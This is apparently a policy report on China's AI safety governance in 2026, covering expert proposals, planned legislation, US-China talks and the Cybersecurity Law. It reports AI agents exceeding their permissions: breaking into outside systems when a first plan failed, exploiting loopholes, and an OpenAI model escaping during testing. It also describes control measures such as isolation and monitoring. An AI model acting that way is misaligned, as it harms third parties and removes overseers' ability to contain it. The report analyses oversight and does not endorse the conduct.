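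The result is still difficult to use because Hu does not name the models, give the number of attempts or explain what the "real systems" were. One model in ten attacking a system once in a thousand runs would be a warning for engineers, but if most of the models did so whenever their first plan failed, a regulator should probably not allow anyone to deploy them as agents. Readers also cannot tell whether Chinese models behaved better or worse than foreign ones, which would matter a lot for policy in Beijing.

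Hu cautions that the incidents do not prove that AI in general is out of control or that any model is conscious. Reading test answers that anyone can find online is much less harmful than breaking into a company's production systems. Some of the evaluations were run without safeguards that the public versions have, so their results do not apply directly to everyday use. A model can also behave deceptively without having intentions like a person's, although Hu adds that the damage can still be real.

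#### Why instructions are not enough

Hu blames the problem partly on training. If developers reward a model mainly for finishing its task and pay too little attention to how it does so, the model may learn to exploit loopholes. Long tasks make this worse because they give the model many chances to try another route. The model also may not stop even when it recognises a risk.

Hu argues that developers need safeguards that work whether or not a model obeys its instructions. Writing "no internet access" in those instructions does not isolate the model from the network, and telling it not to exceed its authority does not limit its permissions. Hu wants isolated networks, the fewest permissions a task requires, software that detects unusual behaviour, and independent audits, all separate from the model. Hu also wants a person to confirm actions that involve money, important data or production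 equipment.

For government and industry, Hu proposes to:

- manage models by grade, according to their capability and the harm they could do, at every stage from research to operation
- strengthen independent testing before release for highly autonomous models
- test again after a major update, a new connection to tools or an increase in permissions
- improve the systems for reporting incidents, passing on warnings and dealing with the consequences
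- protect model weights (the trained parameters), login credentials and important data
- make clear who is responsible for safety in high-risk training and testing

Retesting a model when its tools or permissions change is a useful addition to the usual test at launch. For example, a model might pass its test as an assistant that only answers questions, and the developer might then connect it to a company's payment system. The model is the same, but its errors can now move money. China's filing system already calls for a new assessment after important updates, and Hu would extend this to changes in the model's tools and permissions.

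Hu also wants testers to assess both what each model can do and whether it stays within its limits. A model that is good at hacking but reliably stops when it lacks permission may be safer to deploy than a weaker one that keeps attempting unauthorized access. CAICT's own results mostly concern whether models stay within their limits, whereas a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen mostly measures capability.

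The plan has a practical weakness, which Hu partly acknowledges. China's methods for evaluating laboratory work, dangerous autonomous abilities and behaviour after deployment still need improvement, and developers and governments everywhere are still working out what thresholds should trigger action. Independent testing before release will have limited effect until someone decides what counts as failing. Under Hu's plan, testers find a problem, the developer fixes it and the testers check again, but no one has the power to refuse the release if the developer disagrees.

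These are an expert's proposals and do not commit CAICT or its ministry, but they are fairly close to official language. The chair's statement from the July conference in Shanghai already supported exploring graded management and writing safety standards faster, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The proposals on independent tests and responsibility for risky experiments go further.

### The planning agency promises a law

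Six days after Hu's article, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said at a press conference on the five-year plan that China would speed up AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes the planned legislation as "basic" and "comprehensive" (基础性综合性) and notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI.

This went clearly beyond the position in August, when a Foreign Ministry official spoke only of accelerating research into broader legislation. The NDRC's backing removes one likely source of resistance. But the agency cannot pass a law, and Wang's reported remarks include no date for a bill.

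The longest quotation from Wang is in *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), by Phoenix's AI research institute. According to Wang, the legislation will support the development of data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses of AI, and establish safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang mentions support first, and a law written in the same order might spend several chapters on data centres and industrial funds before addressing safety. It could also regulate "important uses" without covering a model that is not yet in use.

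The phrase "whole life cycle", however, suggests that the standards would cover training, the first stage of a model's life. If they do, and the law makes them compulsory, they would apply to work in the laboratory. TC260 already has guidelines for each stage that the drafters could build on.

Wang also said that developers and operators need to manage risks better and actively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. This is close to what Hu had asked for, and it came from a government official. Wang's published remarks do not distinguish between cases that call for different recipients and timing. A developer that finds a flaw in its agent should probably tell the authorities and affected customers first and the public only once a repair is ready, since an immediate announcement would also inform attackers. If a model escapes, the owners of any systems it might reach need a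 warning within hours.

Alongside these duties, the agency proposed relief for companies. Transition periods and official guidance would reduce the cost of compliance, sandboxes for individual industries would allow trial and error, and departments would regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones. This is sensible for most AI products. A hospital supplier, for example, may well need a year to rewrite its records in a new format. Giving a laboratory a year before it must isolate its hacking tests would be much harder to defend, because those tests can cause damage in an afternoon. A law could easily delay the paperwork while applying the few most important safeguards at once.

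Phoenix describes the announcement as a "safety valve" on AI and one of the most comprehensive safety systems in the world. This description is premature, because so far there is only a plan to write a law.

Wang said action was needed now because several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). A large model developed in China had recently helped to deal with one of them, Wang said, with fairly good results. Wang was almost certainly referring to Hugging Face's use of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The example was also a chance to present a Chinese open-weight model as part of the solution. Wang concluded that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and asked governments to coordinate their warnings about vulnerabilities, their alerts and their responses.

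### The *Qiushi* essay

In July, *Qiushi*'s website had published a commentary on who should take the blame for runaway AI. On 16 November the journal itself printed an essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), under the name Qing Yuan. The journal does not give the author's post or institution, and the name may be a pen name.

Most of the essay is about international politics, but in one passage Qing Yuan warns directly that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that in an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Earlier in the essay, Qing Yuan says advanced agents already show signs of continual self-evolution, and doubts that traditional evaluation methods can predict the limits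 of their abilities.

Matt Sheehan, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. TC260 had described AI seizing control two years earlier, but it is a technical committee that writes for engineers and regulators, whereas Party officials learn from *Qiushi* how to think about a subject. A provincial official who had dismissed talk of human survival as science fiction, or as an American company's marketing, would now have to be more careful.

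There are reasons not to make too much of the warning, which takes up a single sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives examples of some of those dangers, such as criminals using AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, but none of models escaping constraint. The passage also leads to the conclusion that no country can manage such risks alone, which supports Beijing's case for a larger UN role.

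On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which repeats the essay's first part, including the sentence on human survival, and omits the remedies except for a link. The editors could have cut that sentence, and their keeping it suggests that the wording was deliberate. The Party was evidently content for a wider audience to read it.

#### Remedies for a smaller danger

Qing Yuan proposes four groups of remedies. Governments should use AI to speed up governance, by developing open-source tools that identify risks, trace vulnerabilities and detect deepfakes. They should write flexible rules that leave room for experiments, set red lines, and respect each country's right to choose its own model of regulation. Rich countries and China should help developing countries with computing power and training. Finally, countries should cooperate on less sensitive subjects first and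 move to harder ones later.

The second group contains the only general controls on dangerous AI. Qing Yuan repeats the list from Xi's July speech almost word for word and adds red lines, but does not say what they forbid. Qing Yuan neither adopts nor rejects the five red lines that the scientists in Beijing proposed in 2024.

The last group of proposals does not match the warning well. Qing Yuan suggests beginning with climate alerts, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services for ordinary people, because joint projects with visible results build trust. This is a reasonable approach for governments that distrust each other, and a shared flood warning system might get officials used to calling one another in an emergency. But it delays work on the danger that Qing Yuan describes as the most alarming. If frontier models are already escaping their constraints, there may not be time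 to complete the easy projects first.

The essay is more practical on software flaws. Countries disagree about which vulnerabilities companies must report, how serious a flaw must be to require action, and when to publish it. In 2026, according to Qing Yuan, flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries, and the conflicting rules delayed the response. The essay proposes tools for tracing vulnerabilities and, more generally, better alignment between national regulations, but not a common reporting rule, which would be the obvious remedy.

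### From Wuzhen to the police

The problem of sharing information also came up at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November. The conference released the report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Awareness and Collaborative Governance* (前沿人工智能安全与治理2026：风险认知与协同治理). An AI-generated article on Sina Finance, *前沿AI风险跨国扩散，国内监管该怎么跟国际接轨啊？* (2026), summarises some of the findings, but its details may be unreliable.

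The report assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. It found common weaknesses in reporting and sharing incidents, in responding to emergencies and learning from the response, and in cross-border warnings and drills. It also found that countries test models by different standards and have trouble sharing risk data. These are the right things to measure after the Hugging Face break-in. The Sina article adds advice that did not come from the conference, including a good suggestion to isolate models that can find software flaws during training and testing.

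Two regulators could improve their readiness with a one-day drill. One would pretend that a model in its country had reached a server in the other's, and they would time how long it took to find the right person to call. Wang's appeal for coordinated alerts and Qing Yuan's complaint about conflicting rules point to the same missing arrangements. Beijing could organise the domestic half of the drill without waiting for an international agreement.

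International standards are another way to align tests, and China is active in developing them. On 24 November the State Administration for Market Regulation said it had led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general standards on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 are for particular uses, including smart cities and manufacturing. China and several other countries have also drawn up a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data, which the regulator called the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. None of these examples is a test for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that "life-cycle safety standards" could mostly cover ordinary products.

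On 1 December the *People's Daily* printed *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an essay on building a "safe and controllable" system for developing AI. It quotes Xi's Shanghai speech and describes safety and controllability as an increasingly important condition for high-quality development, in line with the argument, standard by then, that safety serves growth.

On 6 December, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau told companies that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. Its advice, reproduced in Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), also said that a company building an app on someone else's filed model must complete its own registration and security assessment. This sounds stricter than Guangzhou's guide, under which such a company need not submit an assessment report, though it may still have to carry out an assessment.

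The bureau also complained about companies that buy security equipment and never use it, or write rules that nobody follows. If a company cannot show that it has applied a rule, the police may treat the rule as evidence of bad management. The bureau recommends that companies recognise and block dangerous requests, check the purpose of sensitive ones, and record where data came from and how they used it.

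The bureau's advice is the most modest of the autumn's proposals and perhaps the one companies will notice first, because the police can inspect them under existing law. Blocking dangerous requests would give some protection against users seeking help with malware. However, the bureau was writing about services and their operators, and its advice would not help much with a model that acts dangerously without receiving a dangerous request.

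### Do the proposals agree?

| Who and when | Standing | Danger stressed | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Yixin, 13 September | Minister's signed article | Subversion, foreign hacking and spying | Security reviews; supervision platform with early warning; specific laws, including for research |
| Hu Naying, 28 October | Expert at a state institute | Models that exceed their limits | Grading; independent tests and retests; incident reporting; protection of weights |
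| Wang Ruomeng, 3 November | Official announcement | AI safety incidents | Faster legislation; life-cycle standards; disclosure; transition periods and sandboxes |
| Qing Yuan, 16 November | Essay in the Party's theory journal | Cross-border harm, including a threat to human survival | Red lines; monitoring and emergency response; shared tools; cooperation on easy subjects first |
| Wuzhen report, November | Conference report | Weak coordination between countries | Points to gaps in incident sharing, emergency response and drills |
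| Police cyber bureau, 6 December | Advice from an enforcement agency | Companies that treat paperwork as safety | Separate assessments for apps; blocking of dangerous requests; usable records |

Most of these proposals call for monitoring, early warning and better handling of incidents. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because Xi had already asked for the same things and officials tend to repeat his lists. The agreement on covering research as well as finished products is more informative. Chen wants laws that include research and development, Hu wants rules for risky training and testing, and Wang promised standards for the whole life cycle. If all three mean it, a new law may narrow or remove the exemption for models that a company does not offer to the public.

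The proposals would handle the same incident differently. Suppose a developer in Shenzhen is testing an unreleased model, and the model leaves its test machine and logs in to a hospital's server. Hu's safeguards should have prevented this. Failing that, they would cut off the model's permissions and require the developer to report the incident. Under Wang's plan, the developer should disclose the incident unless a transition period has postponed that duty. Chen's platform might detect the intrusion if it monitors hospital networks, but officials with his priorities would probably look first for a foreign attacker. Qing Yuan's shared tools might help them trace the source. The police advice would barely apply until the model was offered to the public.

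Different views of the danger also lead to different spending. If the main threat is an American model in hostile hands, China should build stronger models and chips of its own, which fits Chen's call for research into chips and software. If the threat is what any powerful model may do under pressure to finish a task, a stronger Chinese model adds to the risk until someone has tested it. A government can reasonably worry about both, but it has to divide its experts and computers between them.

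The proposals also do not settle how to treat open-weight models. Hu wants developers to protect model weights, which makes little sense for a company that posts them online. Wang said that China would keep encouraging open development, and Chen warned about open-source agents but ended by supporting the open sharing of technology. These positions are compatible only if somebody decides which models are too dangerous to publish. Hu's grades could guide that decision, but Hu's article does not use them for this purpose.

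Only Hu explicitly asks for independent tests before release, and only Chen's security reviews suggest a procedure that might end in a refusal. Both would need a statute, which Wang's legislation could provide. Combining these proposals, all made by people inside the Chinese state, could therefore produce a licence for the most dangerous models. It would still need a threshold and an agency willing to delay a leading Chinese company's release.

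## Beijing's rejection of a slowdown and its talks with Washington

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, while Chen Yixin's article was coming out in Beijing, the heads of three American developers called on AI companies to slow down frontier work. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Beijing dismissed the idea. About two weeks later, it agreed with Washington to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents. Beijing therefore objects to some kinds of international control, but not all.

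### What the executives asked and how Beijing replied

Altman expected progress to stay rapid but thought "it should be slower", according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). He added that competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%.

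Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would put American national security at risk, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on Monday 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. On social media, the ministry described his reply as a response to claims that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States. Guo was therefore answering Amodei's remark about China more than the proposal to slow down.

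Guo's statement the next day was milder. Guo said AI's rapid development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Guo added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role.

Rao describes Beijing as dismissing the American calls for a slowdown. That is a fair description of the outcome, but Guo is not reported to have argued that slower development would be harmful or unworkable. Guo wanted safeguards to keep up with a fast technology, the same point that Ding Xuexiang made with his metaphor of brakes and Xi with his of a galloping horse. Guo did not explain what a developer should do if the safeguards fall behind.

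### Who gains from a pause

Chinese officials have not made a full case against a pause, but one can build a strong case from their statements and from what American officials say about U.S. aims.

A pause would keep every country roughly where it is, which favours the United States as the current leader. The US government openly wants to keep that lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

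Washington also uses export controls to slow China's progress, as Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported in May. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the H200, a second-tier product that requires a licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Beijing can easily see an American request to slow down as having the same purpose as these controls.

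Chinese writers also object to a few countries making the rules for everyone. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November as a companion to the essay on global governance in the journal's November issue, argues against imposing a single regulatory template. It also calls for joint opposition to countries that stretch the concept of national security or put their own security above that of others. Both objections would probably apply to a pause designed in Washington or San Francisco.

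The American case also starts from the race between the two countries. If American laboratories were eight months ahead and both countries progressed at the same speed, a six-month pause by the Americans alone would cut their lead to two months, which Washington has reason to fear. Beijing has reason to fear a joint pause, because the American lead would stay at eight months and may grow afterwards. American companies could keep installing advanced chips during the pause, while Chinese companies could buy few of them.

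A slowdown by American companies alone would help China catch up, so Beijing's complaint that a slowdown would preserve America's lead applies only if China has to stop too or Washington tightens chip controls at the same time. Amodei's remark about a Chinese advantage gave Beijing some reason to expect one of those conditions. But the American researchers' warning may be correct even if it is self-interested, and TC260 and *Qiushi* have described much the same danger.

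The American argument for keeping a lead is also incomplete, because a lead may help against a foreign attacker but does not help contain a model that escapes from its own developer. An OpenAI model escaped in July without any involvement by a Chinese competitor.

Both arguments are much stronger against a general pause than against narrower limits. Isolating a hacking test from the internet might delay a laboratory by a few days, and an independent test before release perhaps by a few weeks. Neither would change the ranking much if both countries required it. Beijing can therefore reject a pause and still accept strict duties for developers, although it has not yet proposed any to Washington.

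### From Geneva to the trade talks

Xi and President Joe Biden had earlier agreed to a dialogue on AI in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings describes the subject of the talks as military uses of AI, while Fudan University describes it more broadly as AI risks and global governance.

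The second attempt began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. American officials went to explore whether the two countries should set up a channel to communicate about AI. Afterwards Guo announced that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

The first session took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States. China's commerce ministry disclosed it in one sentence, after tariffs and the new trade and investment councils, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade talks was practical because the negotiators already knew each other and met often. But it also meant negotiating safety alongside tariffs, so either side could be tempted to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.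 Trade officials would also need help from people who test models, or the Geneva problem could recur in a new form.

Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two AI powers compete but have even more room to cooperate, and that each should play to its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He supported continuing the dialogue, preventing the misuse of AI, and keeping it under human control. In the same account, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking.

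### A dialogue and an incident channel

The visit produced two agreements. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the countries would exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American account, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains the same two items, according to the summary in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

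According to the White House fact sheet, the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new term for it, but Xinhua's announcement calls it AI throughout. Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for an AI far more capable than people, whereas in the fact sheet it means AI in general. The American term alone could give readers the false impression that Beijing had agreed to negotiate about machines that surpass humans.

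The incident channel is the closest thing to a shared safety control that China has accepted from Washington. If an agent from an American laboratory escaped during a test and entered a Chinese port's computers, the port's security staff would see an attack from American addresses and might well suspect the American government. A message within the hour with the name of the model responsible and instructions for blocking it might prevent a dangerous mistake.

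However, the American government can send the message only if it knows about the escape. OpenAI took days to disclose its part in the July break-in, so the channel's value depends on what each country requires its companies to report.

Many other details are missing. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

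An account run by Chinese state media had more demanding ideas. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations explained that time had been very short in September and that the countries planned to work on specifics in November. The account proposed three subjects:

- **Definitions.** The two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control.
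- **Reporting.** They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report.
- **Participation.** China should take a full part in the discussion of AI, and more countries should have a voice.

The second subject goes well beyond the telephone line in the official announcements, because a deadline with consequences would make reporting incidents mandatory. The account also argued that without reports nobody could build a record of cases and learn how such incidents develop. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought that the federal government might move slowly and that California could act first. Neither government had put forward the account's suggestions as its own position.

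### What came of the November round

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the "competent" Chinese authorities without naming them, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). Her answer suggests that another ministry was in charge, most likely the commerce ministry, given where the September session took place.

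In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. Such an exchange would be useful, within limits. Each side could safely explain how it isolates a test or checks whether a model is deliberately underperforming, but handing over the hacking tasks used in its tests might teach the other side new attacks.

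Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Accounts of this meeting differ much more than those of the September one. The Chinese column below comes from Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). The American column combines Bessent's remarks, as reported by AsiaOne, with a statement by Trump in Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

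| Subject | Chinese readout | Trump and Bessent, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Xi wants more communication and coordination to guard against AI risks | The leaders agreed to draw up AI safety rules together |
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | Humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes |
| Major military operations | No mention | Both sides agree that none should start without a human involved |
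| Wider cooperation | Trump wants more in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence" | American laboratories must keep their lead |

The military understanding would be significant if both governments confirmed it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither had explained how it would work. Eight days after the meeting, the article on *Qiushi*'s website still listed limits on autonomous weapons among the subjects for long-term dialogue, so its editors apparently did not consider the matter settled. Even if confirmed, the understanding would restrict how armies use AI, not what laboratories may build.

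Trump's statement about joint rules is also hard to interpret. In Shenzhen he had opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He may accept rules between the two governments but not global ones, though he did not describe any joint rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase appears in neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks.

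By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as scheduled for that month. The officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, or the round may have been delayed. The next obvious occasion for talks is the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, which Bessent expects at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

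Caixin's description accompanied an opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026). Abiri thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is probably a better subject than a pause, because each government could impose these requirements on its own companies without having to give up its place in the AI race.

### The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai

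Beijing's preference for the UN is partly diplomatic, but there is also a reasonable argument for it in principle. A runaway model or a wave of deepfakes could harm people in countries that have no frontier developers and had no say in the risk. However, nearly 200 governments would take a long time to agree, and most of them know little about what happens inside a frontier laboratory. Washington and Beijing could set up a working warning system between themselves much sooner.

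China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi welcomed in his Shanghai speech. The article on *Qiushi*'s website names it alongside the UN as a platform for bringing countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards closer together.

The article gives the organisation a coordinating role and does not propose that it inspect laboratories, set a limit on any model or order a developer to stop. The organisation could still matter for safety if its members adopted a common test for dangerous capabilities, because companies that wanted to sell in all those countries would have a reason to pass it. But China's other plans for international cooperation focus more on computing power, training and applications for developing countries, and the organisation may well do the same.

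The article's advice to start with less sensitive subjects fits this pattern. Verified limits on frontier models would be among the most sensitive, so they would come late.

### Could either side check a limit?

Several prominent Chinese experts, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, signed the scientists' calls for international auditors and verifiable red lines. Others are more cautious. One Tsinghua scholar considers a sweeping framework between China and the United States unrealistic and prefers narrow work where interests overlap, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology, and communication about incidents. The scholar also worries that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

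There are practical reasons for the cautious view. To verify a pause in training, inspectors would have to find the large clusters of chips and establish what they were doing. Big data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. It is much harder to tell what they are running, because a cluster answering users' questions can look from outside like one training a new model. Inspectors would need access to the cluster's records, which a company would be reluctant to show a rival country.

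Export controls make it harder to count the chips in China, because a Chinese company that had obtained restricted chips would not want American inspectors to count them. Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad, so a full count would need help from other governments.

Checking a released model is easier, especially for the United States. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, so an American institute can download and test them without permission. A Chinese institute can test a closed American model only through the developer's service, where the company can watch the test, change the model or cut off access. Beijing could reasonably ask for better access in return for what its developers already reveal. Neither kind of access would cover unreleased models.

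A more modest check could start with each country requiring its laboratories to isolate hacking tests and let a domestic inspector confirm that they had done so. Each country would then share its inspector's method with the other. Neither side would have to give foreigners access to its models or reveal how many chips it owned. Each government would have to trust the other's inspectors at first, and neither has yet offered such an arrangement.

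## Which rules bind a dangerous frontier model in December 2026

China has no law devoted to AI, as the Supreme People's Court acknowledged in September 2026 in *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, its guidance to judges on AI disputes. A developer's duties come instead from rules on computer networks, research ethics and civil wrongs, so a domestic inspector checking how a laboratory isolates its hacking tests would have to rely on those. Some of these rules apply inside a laboratory, unlike the filing system for chatbots, but most of them concern damage to networks rather than what a model can do.

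### The Cybersecurity Law

Article 20, the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. In CSET's English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state supports research on algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". These are all tasks for the state, and none of the law's penalties refers to Article 20.

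The older articles matter more to a developer. They apply to "network operators", which Article 76 defines as network owners, managers and service providers. A network is a system of computers and related equipment that processes information, so the law would cover a cluster of chips in a private laboratory, whether a company uses it to train a model or to run one internally.

| Article | What the company must do | Fine for the company, in yuan | Can regulators suspend the business? |
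|---|---|---|---|
| 23 and 27 | Protect its network, keep logs for at least six months, plan for incidents and report them | 10,000 to 50,000 at first; up to 10 million after exceptionally severe consequences | No |
| 24 | Install no malicious programs; repair security flaws and report them to users and the authorities | 50,000 to 500,000 if it refuses to correct the problem or causes harm; up to 10 million as above | No |
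| 25 | Have listed network equipment and security products certified or tested before sale | 20,000 to 100,000, or up to five times its illegal gains | Yes |
| 29 | Not break into networks, supply tools made for doing so, or knowingly help others to | 100,000 to 1 million; individuals also face up to 15 days' detention | No |
| 49 | Stop and delete banned content, keep records and report it | 50,000 to 500,000 at first; up to 10 million | Yes |

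Regulators can close a service that refuses to delete banned content, but if a laboratory fails to protect its network, Article 61 allows them only to issue correction orders, warnings and fines. Article 58 adds a little to these powers by letting authorities at provincial level or above summon the person in charge when they find a serious security risk or an incident on a network. The company must then remove the danger as they require. If officials knew about an unsafe test, they could probably use this power to make the laboratory stop it.

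The Library of Congress describes the maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) as applying only to operators of critical infrastructure, but Article 61 seems to apply it to other companies when the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. If a laboratory failed to secure its network and its agent then shut down a power grid, the laboratory could arguably face the maximum. Even that fine would be small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

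Article 29 comes closest to a rule on dangerous abilities, because it bans supplying programs or tools "specifically used" for intrusion or data theft. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that can write attack code, since the model has many other uses, but it probably would cover a copy retrained for hacking and sold for that purpose.

The amendment also widened the law's reach abroad. Article 77 previously covered only foreign conduct that harmed critical infrastructure, but now covers any that endangers China's cybersecurity. If the consequences are serious, the police can freeze a foreign organisation's assets. An American developer whose AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computer systems could therefore face Chinese sanctions, even if Beijing had not imposed a test on any Chinese laboratory.

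### Reporting incidents and software flaws

Article 27 requires operators to report incidents "in accordance with regulations", so other rules set the deadlines. Under the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, an ordinary company has four hours to report a relatively serious incident to the provincial CAC office, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The measures grade incidents by consequences, such as the amount of money lost or the number of people whose data leaked.

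Four hours is a demanding deadline, much shorter than the several days OpenAI took to disclose its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the grading suits ordinary hacking better than a model that misbehaves. If an agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer shuts it down before it touches anyone else's computer, the company has lost no money or data. It may therefore have no duty to report the escape, even though this may be the most useful warning a regulator could get.

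A developer may also notice an incident late, and a short deadline achieves little if nobody is checking the logs. According to Phoenix's AI research institute, after OpenAI's disclosure Anthropic found, among more than 141,000 evaluations, three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, using weak passwords and other means.

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued separate rules on software flaws in 2021. The maker of a network product must report a flaw to MIIT's platform within two days of learning of it. People who find flaws in other companies' products normally may not publish them before a fix is ready, and may not send unpublished ones abroad to anyone except the maker. These rules apply whether a person or a model finds the flaw. But they were written for researchers who find a few flaws at a time, and a model that finds hundreds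 in a night could overwhelm the makers and the platform.

A software flaw is also different from a dangerous ability. A developer can repair a flaw that lets people trick a model into revealing its users' data, but a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems may be working as its developer intended.

### The national emergency plan

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised national emergency plan in February 2025. Under Section 3.2.1, local governments and ministries should monitor "AI safety", data security and unusual movements in finance, among other subjects, for early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings.

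The plan does not list AI as a type of emergency. Section 1.3 classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, alongside fires and nuclear accidents, and section 2.1 makes the CAC the coordinator for the three kinds of security incident. The CAC would therefore handle a runaway agent that attacked computers. The National Health Commission, which handles health emergencies, would deal with a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help, and health officials might not learn for some time that AI was involved.

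Several general provisions would be useful in an AI emergency:

- The organisation involved must act at once to contain the event and report it truthfully to the local authorities.
- Anyone else who learns of an emergency should report it, by calling the police on 110 or in another way.
- After issuing a warning, authorities can suspend business or work where the law allows.
- For extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, officials should quickly raise the level of response.

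The last of these fits loss of control rather well. But the plan mainly directs officials, and its power to suspend work depends on other laws. It has four colour-coded warning levels, whose thresholds are set by the State Council or a department it chooses. A threshold for AI would have to define a red warning, for example as a model having copied itself to outside servers, and the plan contains no such definition.

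### Ethics review before research

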